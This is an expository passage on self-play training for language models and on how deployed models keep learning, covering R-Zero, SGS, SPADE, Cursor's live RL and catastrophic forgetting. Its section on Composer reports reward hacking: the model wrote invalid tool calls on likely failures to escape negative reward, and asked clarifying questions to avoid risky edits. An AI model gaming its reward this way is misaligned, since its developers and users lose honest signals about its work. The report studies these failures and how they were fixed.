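The rules of Nim determine which moves are legal and who has won, but no rules determine which sentences are allowed or which copy has won when two copies of a language model argue about economics. The forum post *Self-Play By Analogy* argues that such practice could make a model worse. People who talk only among themselves develop a dialect, and like-minded people who debate an issue tend to end up with more extreme views, partly because they hear only the arguments they started with. *Self-Play By Analogy* predicts, with very low confidence, that a model trained on its own talk would drift in both ways and probably become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

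*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that long conversations between language models end up in similar states whatever topic they began with, which is some evidence of drift.

One solution is to keep using games. SPIRAL, a system from 2025, trains language models by self-play on games played in words over many turns. The games are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, so each game has a clear result. SPIRAL argues that this kind of play encourages reasoning. But people still have to supply the rules, and a model can practise only what the games require.

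Most other systems drop the contest. A proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. In *Position*, the slides for a conference talk, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) call this "not real self-play" because the two roles are not opponents in a zero-sum game. They compare it to a curriculum that writes itself.

### One round of practice

*CompassPlay* (2026) describes the usual loop, which has five steps:

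1. The proposer writes a problem, often after seeing earlier problems or one that the solver has failed.
2. The solver attempts it several times.
3. A verifier marks each attempt right or wrong. For code, an interpreter can run the program, and for a formal proof, software can check every step. The share of attempts that are right is the solve rate, s.
4. The solver earns a reward for each correct attempt, and training updates it in the same way as R1-Zero.
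5. The proposer earns a reward that depends on s, and training makes it more likely to write problems like those that earned the most.

The proposer and solver can be one network with two sets of instructions, or two networks that start from the same weights.

The proposer's reward has to discourage both trivial and impossible problems. One common rule pays 1 − s, but nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Another pays

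1 − 2 · |s − ½|

which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. With eight attempts per problem, the two rules pay as follows:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | First rule | Second rule | Average size of the solver's advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
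| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how strongly each problem moves the solver's weights, calculated with the advantage formula from DeepSeek's GRPO, ignoring signs. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) chose the second rule in *Test-Time Self-Play* because its reward is highest for problems on which GRPO gives the solver the strongest signal. The first rule favours problems that the solver can barely solve.

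Both rules measure only difficulty. A problem can be suitably hard and still teach the model nothing useful, which causes much of the trouble with these systems.

### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

Discussions of this question usually start with two systems from 2025. Neither needs problems written by people, though both begin with a model already trained on human text.

In Absolute Zero, one model, with the same weights, both proposes and solves problems about short computer programs. The proposer writes a program and an input, and an interpreter runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to work out one missing piece: the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself from examples. Because the interpreter runs the code, the model cannot reward itself for a wrong answer, but it can still waste time on trivial problems. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Play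 Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that the proposer tended to write trivial programs such as f(x) = x, which returns its input.

R-Zero trains two separate models on questions whose answers nobody checks. The solver answers each question several times, and R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. The share of matching answers replaces s in the second reward rule. To discourage repetition, R-Zero groups similar questions and subtracts a penalty from each question's reward in proportion to the size of its group. It then discards questions on which agreement is too far from one half, and trains the solver to give the majority answer to the rest.

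Suppose the solver answers a question ten times, and the correct answer is 15. It answers 12 five times, 15 three times and something else twice. The proposer earns the highest possible reward because half the answers agree, even though the most common answer is wrong. Training then makes 12 more probable and 15 less probable, so next time perhaps seven answers out of ten will be 12. This counts as improvement by R-Zero's measure, which rises with agreement whether or not the most common answer is right.

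R-Zero can nevertheless raise scores in mathematics for a while. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two models with about 8 billion weights each. Chengsong Huang was also the first author of the R-Zero paper. On Qwen3-8B-Base, R-Zero raised the score on the 2025 AIME from 7.2% to 13.3%, but the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction fell from 43.1% to 37.6%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it lowered the scores in mathematics, conversation and instruction-following.

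The gains ended in a longer run. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller model, and tested it on math problems it had not trained on. Accuracy peaked in round 4, levelled off, and began to fall in round 9. The paper also tracked four common warning signs, including the variety of the model's output and its uncertainty about the next word, but none of them signalled the decline.

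Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found a similar limit with another method in which a model trains on answers it has labelled itself. A model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 37.1 to 40.3 on math benchmarks by the third round, and one with 7 billion improved from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or made the models worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that labelling errors had built up.

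### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran a proposer and solver for much longer. Their system, SGS, writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof, so a false one cannot pass. It started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that had already trained on Lean proofs. The aim was to solve as many as possible of 3,323 problems, which ranged from grade school to undergraduate level.

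In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every problem. For each problem it has never solved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one, and the solver makes eight attempts at that too. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores how relevant the new problem is and how clearly it is stated. The proposer's reward is

R = R_solve · R_guide

where R_solve is 1 − s, or zero if the problem defeats every attempt or is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Suppose the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts at two different problems. If the Guide gives one of them 0.9 for being clear and relevant, it earns 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. A convoluted problem that gets 0.2 from the Guide earns only 0.15. The solver trains only on problems that it solves at most half the time.

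SGS was still solving new problems after more than 200 rounds and 6 billion generated tokens. In fewer than 80 rounds, it passed the level at which ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems was projected to stop improving. It eventually solved nearly 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary training never solved, although it had up to 8 million attempts in all, compared with 4 million for ordinary training. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to its progress, which levels off at 67.1% of the problems. Some of the rest may be impossible to prove because of errors in their translation into Lean, though the researchers tried to remove such cases.

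They also report that SGS solved more problems than a DeepSeek prover with 671 billion weights. This is less impressive because the large model had four attempts per problem, whereas SGS had made 6.3 million attempts, or almost 1,900 per target if we include attempts at its practice problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the better comparison.

To find out what kept SGS improving, Bailey and colleagues removed parts of it:

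| Version | What happened to the practice problems | Share of targets solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Stayed similar in length and form to the targets | 67.1% projected |
| No Guide | Became long and convoluted | 65.5% projected |
| Proposer never updated | Became too easy as the solver improved | Lower than without the Guide |
| No Guide, and proposer sees no target | Were hard enough, but useless for the targets | No better than ordinary training |

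Without the Guide, more than 80% of the problems eventually required a proof that at least one of several statements was true, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The part the solver had to prove also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove more of these problems than of the full system's problems, so it had more practice, but it solved fewer targets.

The Guide's final advantage is small, at 1.6 percentage points, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1. Showing the proposer an unsolved target seems to have mattered more, since the version without targets or the Guide gained nothing from its practice problems. The targets came from people, so although SGS wrote its own exercises, it relied on human problems to direct them.

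The solver's attempts can also lose variety. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a method related to GRPO, its attempts at each problem became nearly identical. Solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, the proposer received almost no reward, and SGS did no better than CISPO without self-play.

### Writing whole environments

SGS needs only a statement from its proposer because Lean can check any proof. Most tasks need more than a statement, so the proposer in SPADE (Liu and colleagues) writes a whole environment, including the rules for the reward. SPADE uses the same model as proposer and solver.

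The proposer also writes a hint for each environment, and the solver tries the task with and without it. The proposer's reward is the difference between the two average scores. If the solver scores 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without, the reward is 0.5. The reward is zero if the task is trivial, because the solver scores 1 both times, or if it is impossible, because the hint can't help. A high reward therefore suggests that the task is feasible and that the solver has something specific to learn from it.

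SPADE also gives the proposer documents from a large collection of text, along with a record of the environments it has already written. Liu and colleagues argue that without outside material, a model cannot set challenges beyond its own knowledge and tends to amplify its own errors. Yu and colleagues found that outside examples can widen a model's range. They asked models for 1,000 requests under various conditions and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of 12 kinds and GPT-5.5 about 11. When the prompts drew on a whole set of human-written examples, the figure rose to 29. A wider range does not guarantee better training, but a proposer that keeps repeating the same dozen kinds of problem will exhaust them sooner.

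SPADE, using a model with 30 billion weights, scored an average of 5.3 points more than the best system trained on fixed environments across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning. It also raised scores by 5.7 and 13.9 points on two tests of using software tools. By step 384 of one run, the model had moved from simple tasks to ones in which each action depended on what earlier actions had unlocked. This is the broadest success among these systems, but SPADE's steps and SGS's rounds are too different to compare, so the results don't show which system would keep improving for longer.

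### Starting from random weights

All these systems start with a model that has already learned a great deal from human writing. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, instead tried self-play from random weights, as AlphaZero did. A generator writes programs in a tiny language with eight instructions, and an interpreter runs them to produce sequences of bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text, images and sound. A learner then practises predicting the next byte.

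A random model can make progress at this because it gets feedback on every byte, rather than only after producing a complete correct answer. The generator also cannot make syntax errors, because any string of instructions is a valid program.

Rewarding the generator for sequences that are hard to predict would not work, because it could simply output random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward sequences that would move the learner's weights in a direction in which they have already been moving:

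r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ δθ⟩|

∇L(y) describes how training on sequence y would change the weights, and δθ is how far each weight has moved since the halfway point of training so far. P adjusts for differences in step size between weights, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results.

Suppose the learner has only two weights, which have recently moved by 3 and 1, and ignore P. A sequence that would change them by 2 and 1 earns 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. A sequence that would change them by 1 and −3 earns 1 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 0, although it would move the weights further. Random noise earns little because it tends to push the weights in directions unrelated to past learning. A sequence that the learner has mastered also earns little, because it hardly moves the weights.

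Cowsik and colleagues trained models of various sizes on up to 34 billion tokens of generated data. With more computing, the models became steadily better at predicting text, images, music and speech, none of which they had trained on. A learner trained on randomly chosen programs improved much more slowly. By round 512, the generator had found a program for the Fibonacci sequence. Random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average to find it.

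The experiment is small, with fewer than 25 million weights in each model, and it relied on some human data, because the researchers used performance on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. Models also learned text and code better from data produced by a hand-designed grammar than from self-play. The method could not replace human text, because computation on abstract programs cannot reveal facts such as the capital of France. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish such facts about a particular world from patterns that occur almost everywhere, such as repetition and nesting, and claim only that self-play can teach the patterns.

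### When generated problems stop teaching

Liu, Qi and colleagues have a general explanation for the plateaus. They argue that self-play progresses only while the generated data contain more and more *learnable information*, meaning patterns that this particular learner could pick up and reuse. To define it, they consider every model P that the learner could become within its limits on size and computing, and choose the one that minimises

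|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

where X is the data. The first term is the length of a description of the model, and the second is how unpredictable the data remain once the learner has the model. The first term, for the best model, measures the learnable information. A million zeros contain almost none because a tiny model predicts them perfectly. A million coin flips also contain almost none, since no model can predict them. Records of good chess games contain a lot, but only for a learner large enough to pick up the patterns.

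Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that a model can learn something new even when the same weights produce the problems, the answers and the marks, because posing and checking a problem can be much easier than solving it. For example, a model can multiply two prime numbers and then practise recovering them from the product. The computation gives it something to learn even though it receives no new facts. If the primes are too large, however, the product is effectively random to the model, and it learns nothing from practising.

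They conclude that progress will last only if the proposer and verifier improve along with the solver, the model grows or spends longer thinking as the data become richer, and the system seeks out new material from outside.

The rerun of R-Zero gives this account some support. In each round, Wang, Li and colleagues trained a small model on the previous round's questions and answers and measured how much harder the new ones were to predict:

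C = (average difficulty of the new round) − (average difficulty of the previous round)

C reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked and six rounds before it began to fall. The paper reports the same pattern in five other methods and recommends stopping once C has stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds.

However, C is a better measure of novelty than of learnable information. A low value can be a sign that a system is repeating itself, but a high value doesn't show learning, because random text would also raise C by being very hard for the small model to predict, while teaching nothing. Cowsik and colleagues tested for learnable information more directly by training new learners on data from different stages of their generator's development. Data that included later stages contained more learnable structure and led to better predictions of text, audio and images.

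The evidence for the three requirements is more mixed. Almost by definition, a model cannot keep learning from data that contain nothing it can learn. But SGS improved for more than 200 rounds without making its model larger or updating its Guide. AlphaZero also became superhuman with a network of fixed size and no new material beyond the rules. A larger model and outside information may eventually be necessary, but self-play can evidently achieve a lot without them when its checks are reliable. The case for outside material is stronger for language models, since SGS needed its human targets and SPADE found its document collection critical to its success.

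### Attempts to do without a verifier

A code interpreter cannot grade an essay or a piece of advice, so another language model often acts as the judge, but such judges are easy to mislead. Yu and colleagues tested several on 150 cases in which length, formatting or tone might distract from quality. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer 54% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 36%, compared with 50% for guessing. Written grading criteria raised both to about 75%, which still leaves many errors for a model to exploit in training.

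In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama and colleagues give Qwen3-8B one difficult programming problem and train a proposer and a solver just for that problem. The proposer writes easier problems that might lead up to it. In one example, the target involves the greatest common divisors of groups of numbers, and an easier problem asks for the largest number that divides at least K items in a list. The proposer also writes a Python program that solves each easier problem. Running the program on test inputs produces the correct outputs, which the solver must match. The paper describes its method as working without a verifier, but this is true only of the problem that the user wants solved.

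The training raised the share of correct answers by 35 percentage points without any check on the answers to the target problems. Most of the gain came in the first ten steps, and performance then stayed level. The test included only problems that the original model solved occasionally but less than 70% of the time. The gain was close to zero on problems that model solved in 10% of attempts or fewer. The method therefore seems to make a model more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve. It also depends on the interpreter, so it offers little help with essays.

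G-Zero comes closer to removing the verifier altogether. The proposer writes a request and a hint, and a second model, the generator, answers without seeing the hint. The proposer's reward is based on

δ = average over tokens of [log π(token | request) − log π(token | request, hint)]

where π is the generator's probability for each token of its original answer. If the hint makes the generator less likely to write what it wrote before, δ is positive. Suppose the average token had a probability of 0.50 without the hint and 0.40 with it. Then δ is about ln(0.50 / 0.40) = 0.22. The generator also answers with the hint, and training pushes it toward that answer and away from its unaided one.

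But δ measures only how much the hint affects the generator, so a misleading hint can produce a high δ just as a helpful one can. Huang and colleagues discard the half of the pairs with the highest δ, partly because the hints in those pairs may have given away the answer. They also use hand-written rules to remove answers that are repetitive or much longer than the original. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that, after this filtering, the answer written with the hint is usually better.

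| Model and test | Before training | R-Zero | G-Zero, round 1 | G-Zero, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 10.4 | 14.9 | 12.2 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 13.3 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, average of seven scores | 34.0 | 32.6 | 35.0 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, conversation | 24.1 | 21.7 | 23.9 | 27.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average of seven scores | 42.8 | 40.9 | 43.1 | 43.9 |

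G-Zero avoided R-Zero's losses in instruction-following, and its mathematics scores rose even though less than a tenth of its first round of training data was mathematics. The average gains are small, at 1.5 and 1.1 points, and four of the seven scores in each average come from the same instruction-following test. Another language model assigned the conversation score. More importantly, Huang and colleagues report only two rounds of G-Zero. In its longer run, R-Zero improved until its fourth round and began to decline only in its ninth, so two rounds are too few to show whether G-Zero would eventually decline too.

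## Do language models learn from their work after release?

A model that practised on millions of problems before its release can still repeat a mistake the day after a user corrects it. Suppose an online shop stores its prices in cents, and a coding assistant writing a discount function for the shop reads a stored price of 1999 as $1,999 instead of $19.99. The programmer explains that prices are in cents, and the assistant fixes the code. How much of this correction the assistant retains a week later depends on how its maker lets the model change after release. The four usual ways are in-context learning, written memory, periodic retraining and frequent weight updates.

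### What becomes of one correction

With in-context learning alone, the correction lasts only until the conversation ends. Until then, it is part of the text the model reads before producing each new token, so the next function it writes will probably treat prices as cents too. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on this problem, notes that a window of 128,000 tokens can hold about 300 pages of such text.

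With written memory, the assistant saves the correction in a file, for example as a note that prices are in cents, and the surrounding software inserts the note into the model's input at the start of the next session. Chatbots do this with summaries of past conversations, and coding assistants do it with files of project instructions. A copy of the model that does not receive the file will make the same mistake.

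Periodic retraining puts the correction, at best, among the training data for the next version. One shop's convention would be a single line in an enormous body of text, so the next version would probably not learn it. It is more likely to learn a general habit, such as checking units before doing arithmetic with prices, because that habit comes up in many conversations. The largest laboratories still update their models through numbered releases. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), and Fable 5.2 by 10 November, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model, was also released as a new version.

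Developers can update an existing model without training a new one from scratch. Inc. Russia describes a Georgia Tech method called Synapse, in which one language model writes articles, questions and sample answers about new events, and developers train an existing model on them. In a test on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of questions correctly after this training, compared with 63.32% for one of the best alternatives. The updated models were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary database search on exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed.

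When the maker updates a model frequently from use, it turns users' reactions into rewards and releases new weights within hours. The programmer's complaint lowers the reward for what the assistant did, so the model becomes slightly less likely to do similar things for any customer. However, the new weights still hold no usable record that this programmer's shop counts money in cents.

### Notes that a model keeps for itself

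A model that keeps notes has to choose what to record before it is clear what will be useful. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) examines this problem. Qubit reports the experiments in detail. Anthropic gave two of its models an empty folder and had them play the video game *Pokémon Red* for about 10,000 steps. The older model, Sonnet 3.7, wrote almost a million characters in 413 files and earned one of the badges that mark progress in the game. Fable 5 wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files and earned four badges.

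Sonnet's notes soon went out of date, and at one point it spent 17 steps in a row creating and deleting files. Fable 5 mostly recorded information it could not get from the game again, such as strategies it had tried. Fable 5 is a much newer model, so better notes may explain only part of its lead.

An incorrect note can hinder a model more than having no note. Later in its Pokémon game, Claude had to cross a cave from west to east. It had noted that a building near the western entrance was on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it believed it had already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never got through. Anthropic then had Claude compare its notes with the exact session log, a process the company calls dreaming. Claude found the error, corrected the note and reached the city beyond the cave in just under 2,000 steps. Thomas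 points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that dreaming edits saved text and does not retrain the model, and that these are single runs chosen by Anthropic rather than a statistical comparison.

Dreaming also lets copies of a model pool what they have learned. The Decoder reports that it can read up to 100 past sessions and write a new set of notes from them, leaving the old set intact. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents* adds that it looks for patterns across multiple agents and sessions, and that developers can review the changes before they take effect. If one copy at the shop learns about the cents, every copy that reads the shared notes can know by the next day.

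This kind of pooling is more like colleagues sharing written notes than like OpenAI Five, because each lesson has to be put into words that every copy must read again in each session. A sense of when a function has grown too complicated is harder to put into words than a fact like "prices are in cents." However, people can read, check and delete the notes.

Notes can also build up over many sessions. Anthropic had Claude work through about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a company Anthropic had bought, and gradually write linked pages about them. According to InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026), accuracy on 25 test questions rose from 13% to 48% over 128 sessions, a gain of about nine questions. On questions that required combining several documents, Claude scored 87% with the pages and 73% with ordinary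 search.

Notes do less well when the work changes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B three unrelated kinds of task in turn: using software tools, answering finance questions, and doing biology tasks. One method, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. It raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all the gain disappeared once GEPA had rewritten the instructions for biology. ACE, which edits a list of lessons item by item, was only slightly more stable. In a different test, where the kind of task stayed the same and the model's earlier actions affected what it faced next, ACE beat the unaided model at every task length.

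### Cursor trains on its customers' reactions

Cursor, the code-editor company that trains Composer, also changes the weights of models that customers are using. Two posts by its staff describe how, and all their figures come from the company itself.

The method began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, writes that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a huge record of what people accept and reject. He illustrates the reward with a simplified case. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

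0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. The model does best by making suggestions only when the chance is above 25%, and Cursor doesn't have to train a separate model to estimate that chance. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and further suggestions that might follow.

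Like OpenAI Five's training, this method needs fresh data, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can compute the next change. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours, during which the model would handle about 25 to 33 million requests.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so Tab mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

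Cursor had trained Composer, which does longer jobs, in simulated coding sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. Cursor therefore trains Composer on real sessions as well. It collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, and uses them to update all the weights. It then runs tests, including CursorBench, and deploys the new version if nothing important has got worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

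Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With live training, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. If the 2.28% is a relative change, a rate of 80% would rise to about 82%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users or a margin of error, so the results support little more than a small improvement.

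### How Composer avoided bad marks

Live training gave Composer chances to raise its reward without doing better work. The model reads files and runs commands by writing requests in a fixed format, known as tool calls. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

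Composer must have learned this indirectly, since training never used the discarded examples. Training likely kept lowering the probability of valid calls that ended in failure, which raised the probability of broken calls because probabilities add up to one. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

The other case was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and a clarifying question involves no edit, so Composer began to ask questions instead of attempting risky changes. Asking is often right, as it would have been about the shop's prices, but the reward did nothing to limit the questions. Cursor's monitoring showed the rate of edits falling steeply, and the team changed the reward.

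Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because a model that fools a simulated test gets a higher score, while a customer who gets bad work complains. This applies only to failures that customers notice. Cursor was tracking how often its model edited code, which is how it found that the model was asking clarifying questions instead. A model could also learn habits that please people at the time but harm them later.

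### A slow and noisy version of the game agent's loop

Many copies of Composer act at once, users' reactions supply a reward, and one shared set of weights learns from all of it. In one respect this goes further than OpenAI Five, which learned nothing from its games against the public. Composer keeps learning from the people it works for. The comparison with OpenAI Five's training is less favourable:

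| | OpenAI Five, in training | Composer, in use |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | About once a minute | Up to once every five hours |
| Source of experience | Games against itself | Customers' requests |
| Reward | Winning, and progress toward it | Signs that a customer is satisfied |
| Supply of experience | As many games as the hardware can run | As much work as customers bring |

At one version every five hours, Cursor would produce about 1,500 versions of Composer in ten months, compared with OpenAI Five's 220,000. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an earlier version's behaviour makes it easier to reinforce a habit past the point where it helps, so Cursor has good reason not to let its data get older.

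The reward from customers is also much weaker evidence of quality. A customer may delete good code because the plan changed, or keep bad code out of haste. In simulation, a developer can reset the machine and have the model try the same problem 16 times, but a customer normally wants one answer. According to Jackson and colleagues, even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that only large batches produce progress.

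Longer tasks will slow the feedback loop further. Most users respond to an edit within an hour, but an agent working in the background may get feedback only every few hours. Cursor expects this feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging finished work.

Other companies can now buy a similar service. Inc. Russia reports that a startup called Trajectory connects a customer's applications to an open model, collects data on how well the model does its job, and retrains it automatically. Its customers include Harvey, which uses the service to train models on contract analysis.

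### Why a new lesson damages old ones

Frequent updates are risky because a network stores everything in the same weights. Take a network with two weights that computes

output = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂

Both weights start at 1, and the network has already learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2. It is then trained on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. This changes only w₁, because x₂ is zero, and raises it from 1 to 3. The new answer is right, but the old input now gives 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would give the right answer for both inputs, but training didn't find them because the new example contained no information about the old one. In a large network, the same process can erase whole abilities, and this is called catastrophic forgetting.

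O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues measured how quickly this happens in a language model in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026). They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a small adapter and merged it into the weights before moving on to the next. Afterwards they asked the model questions about the first nineteen facts. Some questions required the model to use a fact, not just repeat it.

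| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about the first 19 facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement in two formats | 1% |
| Imitating answers by a teacher that could see the fact | 13% |
| Writing its own answers, with that teacher's guidance | 27% to 31% |
| 24 varied examples | 46% |

Varied examples helped mainly by protecting what the model already knew. When O'Neill and colleagues switched to varied examples for ten later facts, without changing how they taught an earlier one, the share of correct answers about the earlier fact rose by 37.6 percentage points. Switching to varied examples for the earlier fact made no clear difference.

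Even 46% is a poor result for twenty sentences. When the researchers put the fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights, the original model answered 91% of questions acceptably, although the grading was more lenient. For something like the shop's rule about cents, a note is clearly the better tool today.

Models sometimes retained part of what they had learned about facts they seemed to have forgotten. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which a model taught by repetition failed every question about a fact. In the median case, the statement of the fact still kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training.

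### Remedies and their results

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts the remedies into three families, and the two-weight network illustrates each. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, and training on both inputs leads to the weights 3 and −1. Regularization penalises changes to weights that matter for the old examples. If moving w₁ away from 1 is penalised as heavily as missing the new target of 3, training stops with w₁ at 2, and both answers are off by one. The third family adds capacity. The developer freezes w₁ and w₂ and adds a third weight that is active only for the new input. Setting this weight to 2 makes both answers right, provided that something switches it on at the right times.

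Replay is the standard way to limit forgetting, but it requires the original training data, which whoever is updating the model often doesn't have. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) looks for methods that work without that data, and traces much of the forgetting to the weights that score each token as a candidate for the next word. Each token has its own set of these weights, and the damage is concentrated in the sets for tokens that the new training text rarely uses.

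Suppose a model trains on Korean text that never contains the English word "dollar", and gives the word a probability of 0.0001 at each step. The correct next token is always something else, so each step pushes the score for "dollar" down slightly. Adam, a widely used update rule, divides the average recent push on a weight by the typical size of those pushes. Here that ratio is 0.0001 / 0.0001 = 1, so Adam turns each tiny push into a full-sized step, always in the same direction. A one-line change to the update rule removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven stable set-ups, on models with up to 12 billion weights. Adding replay raised the figure to 79.8% in one Korean test.

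Another way to protect old knowledge is to have the model teach itself. In the three-task experiment, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested SDFT, a method that trains the model on the new task while keeping its predictions close to those of its previous version. Of the eight methods tested, only SDFT finished with scores at or above the starting point on all three tasks. But protecting old knowledge also preserves outdated facts. When models had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia, the self-teaching methods struggled. Reinforcement learning with GRPO adapted best, though it was sensitive to errors in the reward.

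Google Research has focused on models whose parts learn at different speeds. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, describe a model as a set of smaller learning problems and aim to reduce or avoid forgetting. Titans, an earlier Google design, contains a small memory network that changes its own weights during use when the input is surprising. Hope, which is built on Nested Learning, extends this to blocks that update at several different rates. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a Hope-style model learned two rare languages in sequence and did almost as well on them as when it had learned only one. With ordinary in-context learning, the model forgot the first language after learning the second.

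In October 2026 Behrouz and Mirrokni published a method for transferring learned information from a model's fast parts to its slow ones, as Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains. The model takes in new information, then stops accepting input for a "sleep" phase. In that phase it activates small groups of previously unused weights, trains them to reproduce what the fast parts had learned, and clears the fast parts for reuse. It then trains on examples it has generated. In a test with previously unseen languages, this method caused almost no loss on the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning made the model forget them.

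These results come from models far smaller than commercial ones. The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, and the sleep method's mathematics test used a model with 8 billion. Bing Liu, who co-wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was probably just making the model forget "a little bit less". He added that people still package the training data neatly for the model, while a worker has to work out alone what there is to learn.

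Training a model while it is in use also does not guarantee lasting learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested In-place TTT, which adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them. The method's scores on the three tasks stayed flat or fell.

### When a network stops being able to learn

A network can keep its old knowledge and still lose the ability to learn more, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by training an image network on 2,000 tasks in sequence, each to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from as high as 89% early on to 77% near the end, about the same as a much simpler linear model. Many units had stopped responding to anything, and some weights had grown so large that further training barely changed what the network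 did. Repeatedly resetting a few of the least useful units to small random values preserved the network's ability to learn.

A similar effect may explain why OpenAI Five levelled off below Rerun. Later systems have used resets. BBF, the Atari agent that learned from two hours of play, periodically moved part of its network back toward random weights. Google's sleep method clears its fast memory after each transfer to make room for new material.

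It is much less clear whether large language models suffer from the problem in live use. The tests of forgetting described above cover three tasks or twenty facts, too few to reveal a decline that took hundreds of tasks to appear in Dohare's network. A model that Cursor updated five times a day would pass 2,000 versions in a little over a year. But a new Composer generation starts from a fresh round of training before then, which would also hide any decline.

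### Combining lessons from different jobs

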